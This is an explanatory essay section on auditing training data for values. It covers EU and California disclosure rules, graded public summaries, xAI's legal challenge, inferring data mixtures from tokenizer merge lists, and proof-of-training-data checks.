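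Companies' model cards have been even less informative. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Google's for Gemini 3, both from 2025, describe the training data very briefly, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Developers have since published more, mainly because of a European law.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open. The rule took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect.

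Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training and treats each source of data differently:

| Source | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up over 3% of the public data of its type, and a general description of the rest | Each dataset's share of the corpus |
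| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Who supplied it |
| Web pages the developer crawled | The crawlers' names, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | How much came from each domain |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | Who the users are |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it | The instructions those models received |
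| Other data, such as human labels | A description in prose | The annotators' backgrounds |

The missing shares are the biggest problem for an audit of values, because an auditor can't calculate an overrepresentation ratio from a list of sources alone. The European Commission deliberately left out "the exact mix and composition of data sources", and developers only have to place the total amount of text in one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both C4 and Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, although Olmo 3's is nearly forty times the size of C4.

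Developers have to describe demographic characteristics of the overall data only if the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to provide. The list of domains covers only pages the developer crawled itself. A developer that used Common Crawl's archive can name the archive without listing its domains.

An auditor could still look up which sites Common Crawl had collected, but would need to know which of its crawls the developer used. Most developers did not disclose this, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. The lab also found that no developer had named the sites it crawled, although the template asks for them. It criticised vague wording, such as a company's statement that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content.

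The lab's running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries, and it considers 46 other models to be missing one. It grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and for usefulness (whether people can find it and understand it):

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
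| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

A summary can earn a good grade while revealing little about the corpus. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a method for grading summaries against 242 criteria based on the template. They gave the summary for Bria 3.2 a B+ and an A. The company trained this model only on licensed data. The template requires very little information about such data, so a nearly perfect summary can leave an auditor with no idea who created the material.

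### What one summary can answer

The summary for Bielik v3, a Polish language model from the open collaboration SpeakLeash, includes some optional details that are useful to an auditor. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, it states that the data draws on Polish and EU law and administration and includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which are spoken in parts of Poland.

An auditor can therefore confirm from the summary that two small languages are in the data, but the template doesn't require their shares to be reported, and these could be tiny.

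The summary only hints at who wrote the text. Officials and lawyers presumably wrote most of the legal text, and volunteers wrote the Wikipedia pages. Neither group is likely to be typical of Polish adults, but the summary can't show how far their views differ from other people's because the template has no entry for opinions or values. An auditor might guess that legal text puts more weight on order than forum posts do, but would need the documents to test this.

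The template's closest question to the topic of violence is about what the developer did to remove illegal content, such as terrorist material. It doesn't cover how much illegal content there was or how much remains. It also leaves out most writing about violence, because most of it is legal.

Bielik is a modified version of a model by the French company Mistral, and the template asks developers who modify a model to describe only the data they added. Even a very detailed description of that data would leave out the text that Mistral collected, which is probably where Bielik got many of its values.

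### Representative data in high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring that training data match a population. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams. Their training data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used.

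Unlike the public summary, this requirement specifies a reference population, but it concerns people rather than their opinions. A hiring system trained on applications from every age group and region might satisfy it even if the recruiters who labelled the applications all valued obedience over initiative. The evidence also goes to regulators rather than the public.

The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems like these.

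### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data. None of the topics covers the demographics of the people who wrote the text or the opinions in it.

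The requirement to describe cleaning could help an auditor, but the early disclosures are very general. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and divides their data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't tell how one model's data differs from another's.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California shortly before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is too vague, that it unconstitutionally compels speech, and that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property.

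California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and see where biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the state, adds that without such disclosure, a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Claims Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so developers still have to comply. The appeal is only about whether to suspend enforcement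 against xAI for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever way the court rules.

### Reasons and trade secrets

More detailed lists of sources may not be enough. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there or how anyone could contest it. Developers improvise as they build datasets, then describe the process as if it had been orderly, so readers never learn that they considered other options. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these choose which pages to collect. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages published by institutions.

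Lucy and colleagues tested quality filters and found that they kept a far larger share of pages from some occupations than from others, which supports Orr's view that these choices are important. A summary that listed "filtered web pages" would be accurate but wouldn't show any of this.

The reasons for a filtering decision don't always reveal its effects. The origin of C4's word list sounded harmless, and Dodge and colleagues discovered how much African American English the list removed only by comparing the text with and without the filter. An auditor who can get either an explanation of a filter or a sample of what it removed, but not both, should usually choose the sample.

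Developers object to disclosure mainly because it could help their competitors. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This concern is reasonable for the proportions of a data mixture, which can be expensive to find, as they were for Olmo 3. It is much less convincing for a statistic such as the share of documents about the death penalty that support it, which would hardly help a rival build a better model.

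Copyright is another reason for secrecy. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its training data for $1.5 billion, and Orr notes that such cases give companies an incentive to reveal less. Publishing a description of the opinions in a corpus would carry less risk of a lawsuit than publishing a list of its books.

Disclosure also has practical limits. The European Commission lets developers of older models leave gaps in their summaries if the information would be disproportionately difficult to find, as long as they explain why. Authorship is hard to document for any web corpus. Opinions are easier, because a large developer could afford to label a sample of documents as Ceron and colleagues did.

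### Open corpora as stand-ins

If a developer discloses none of this, an auditor can study a similar corpus that is open. This involves four steps:

1. List the sources that the closed corpus probably contains, using the developer's summaries and technical reports.
2. Find open corpora with the same sources, from similar years and with similar filters.
3. Measure the category of interest separately in each source.
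4. Combine the results under several assumptions about the sources' shares, and report the whole range.

The range is often wide. Suppose an auditor thinks that 60% of a closed corpus is filtered web text much like FineWeb, where about 0.3% of pages promote hate or violence. If none of the other 40% does, the total for the corpus is 0.18%, but if 2% of it does, the total is 0.98%. The 60% is also a guess, since the EU template doesn't require the real figure.

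The open corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared had highly correlated stances on policy, so support for the policies would probably follow much the same order in a closed corpus of mostly English web text. The open corpora differed more in their left-to-right ratios, so they are a less reliable guide to how far a closed corpus leans left or right overall.

The method is weakest for material that developers don't take from the open web, such as licensed archives, users' conversations and preference data. Post-training data can differ sharply from web text, as Olmo 3's did in its political leaning, so auditors can't learn anything about the examples a company's staff and contractors wrote by studying a stand-in for its pretraining corpus.

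### Reading a tokenizer's merge rules

A more direct clue comes from the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Most modern language models use a type called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which learns its tokens from a collection of text:

1. Split the text into its smallest units (bytes, which for plain English are single characters).
2. Count every pair of neighbouring units.
3. Merge the most common pair into a new unit, and add this merge to a list.
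4. Count again with the new unit in place, and repeat, usually tens of thousands of times.

The finished list is in order of frequency at each step, so it contains evidence about the text. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) introduced a way to work backwards from the list to the mixture. If $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$, and $c_{i,t}(x)$ is how often pair $x$ appears in that category's text at step $t$, then the pair $m_t$ that the tokenizer merged must satisfy

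$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,t}(m_t) \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,t}(x)$$

for every other pair $x$. The auditor estimates the counts from public samples of each language or source, then searches for the shares that best fit all the inequalities together.

A made-up example with two languages shows how this narrows the answer. These are the numbers of times each pair appears per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
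|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 0 |
| es | 12 | 24 |
| en | 14 | 26 |
| in | 24 | 7 |

Let $a$ be the English share. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "es", then $30a \ge 12a + 24(1-a)$, so English makes up at least 57% of the text. If it merged "en" before "in", then $14a + 26(1-a) \ge 24a + 7(1-a)$, so English makes up at most 66%. These two merges narrow the share to a range of nine percentage points, and a real merge list has thousands more.

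The method recovered the shares with high precision for tokenizers trained on known mixtures of languages, programming languages or data sources. It also produced estimates for several commercial models, all now outdated. By these estimates, languages other than English made up about 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 47% for Mistral NeMo's. Code made up about 60% of the training data for the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and an early Claude.

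These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. A developer might include extra Hindi so the tokenizer handles it efficiently, then train the model on much less of it. Developers also reuse one another's tokenizers. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by extending GPT-3.5's, so part of its merge list reflects OpenAI's data. The method also needs the merge list, which a company can keep private.

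Even an exact figure for each language would reveal little about values. Brazilians and Portuguese people write in the same language, and so do opponents and supporters of the death penalty. Essays for and against it contain nearly the same pairs of letters, so the merge list would hardly change if a corpus moved from one side to the other. The language mix is more useful for finding gaps. If almost none of the data was in Swahili, the model probably had little chance to learn the views of people who write only in that language.

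### Confidential access for auditors

An auditor could learn much more by examining the corpus without publishing it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act already gives national market surveillance authorities the right to full access to the training data, including remotely, where their work requires it. Researchers who want to study the values in a general-purpose model's corpus have no similar right.

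The text could stay on the developer's computers during such an audit. The auditor could supply the classifier and choose a random sample, and the developer could run the classifier and release only the totals. The auditor would also need to read some of the documents on site to check the classifier's precision and recall on this corpus. The published result could be, for example, that 0.2% of tokens promote violence, with a confidence interval, which would reveal nothing about where the developer got its data.

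The developer could still cheat by providing a cleaner corpus than the one it used. One safeguard is to have it publish a hash of the corpus before the auditor chooses the sample. Changing even one document would change the hash, so the developer couldn't swap documents afterwards. But the hash can't show that the model was trained on those documents.

### Proof that a model was trained on the declared data

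Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a solution to this problem in 2023, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which documents it used between one copy and the next. A verifier with access to the copies and the data can then make two kinds of check:

- **Repeat part of the training.** Starting from one saved copy and training on the declared documents should produce the next copy, apart from tiny numerical differences. If it doesn't, the developer probably used other data.
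- **Look for fresh memories.** A model temporarily becomes unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on. If a saved copy shows no such advantage on the documents that the developer says it has just used, the record is probably false.

Repeating the training takes a lot of compute, so a verifier would check only some of it. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer hid extra documents in 10 of them. Repeating 20 random segments would catch this only about 18% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require repeating about a quarter of the run. The second check takes much less compute, so a verifier could apply it to every segment, but it might miss a few undeclared documents among many genuine ones.

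Small additions to training data can affect a model's values, as Tice and colleagues found when they made documents about well-behaved AIs roughly 1% of the data. A verifier would therefore need to detect small amounts of undeclared text and check post-training as well as pretraining.
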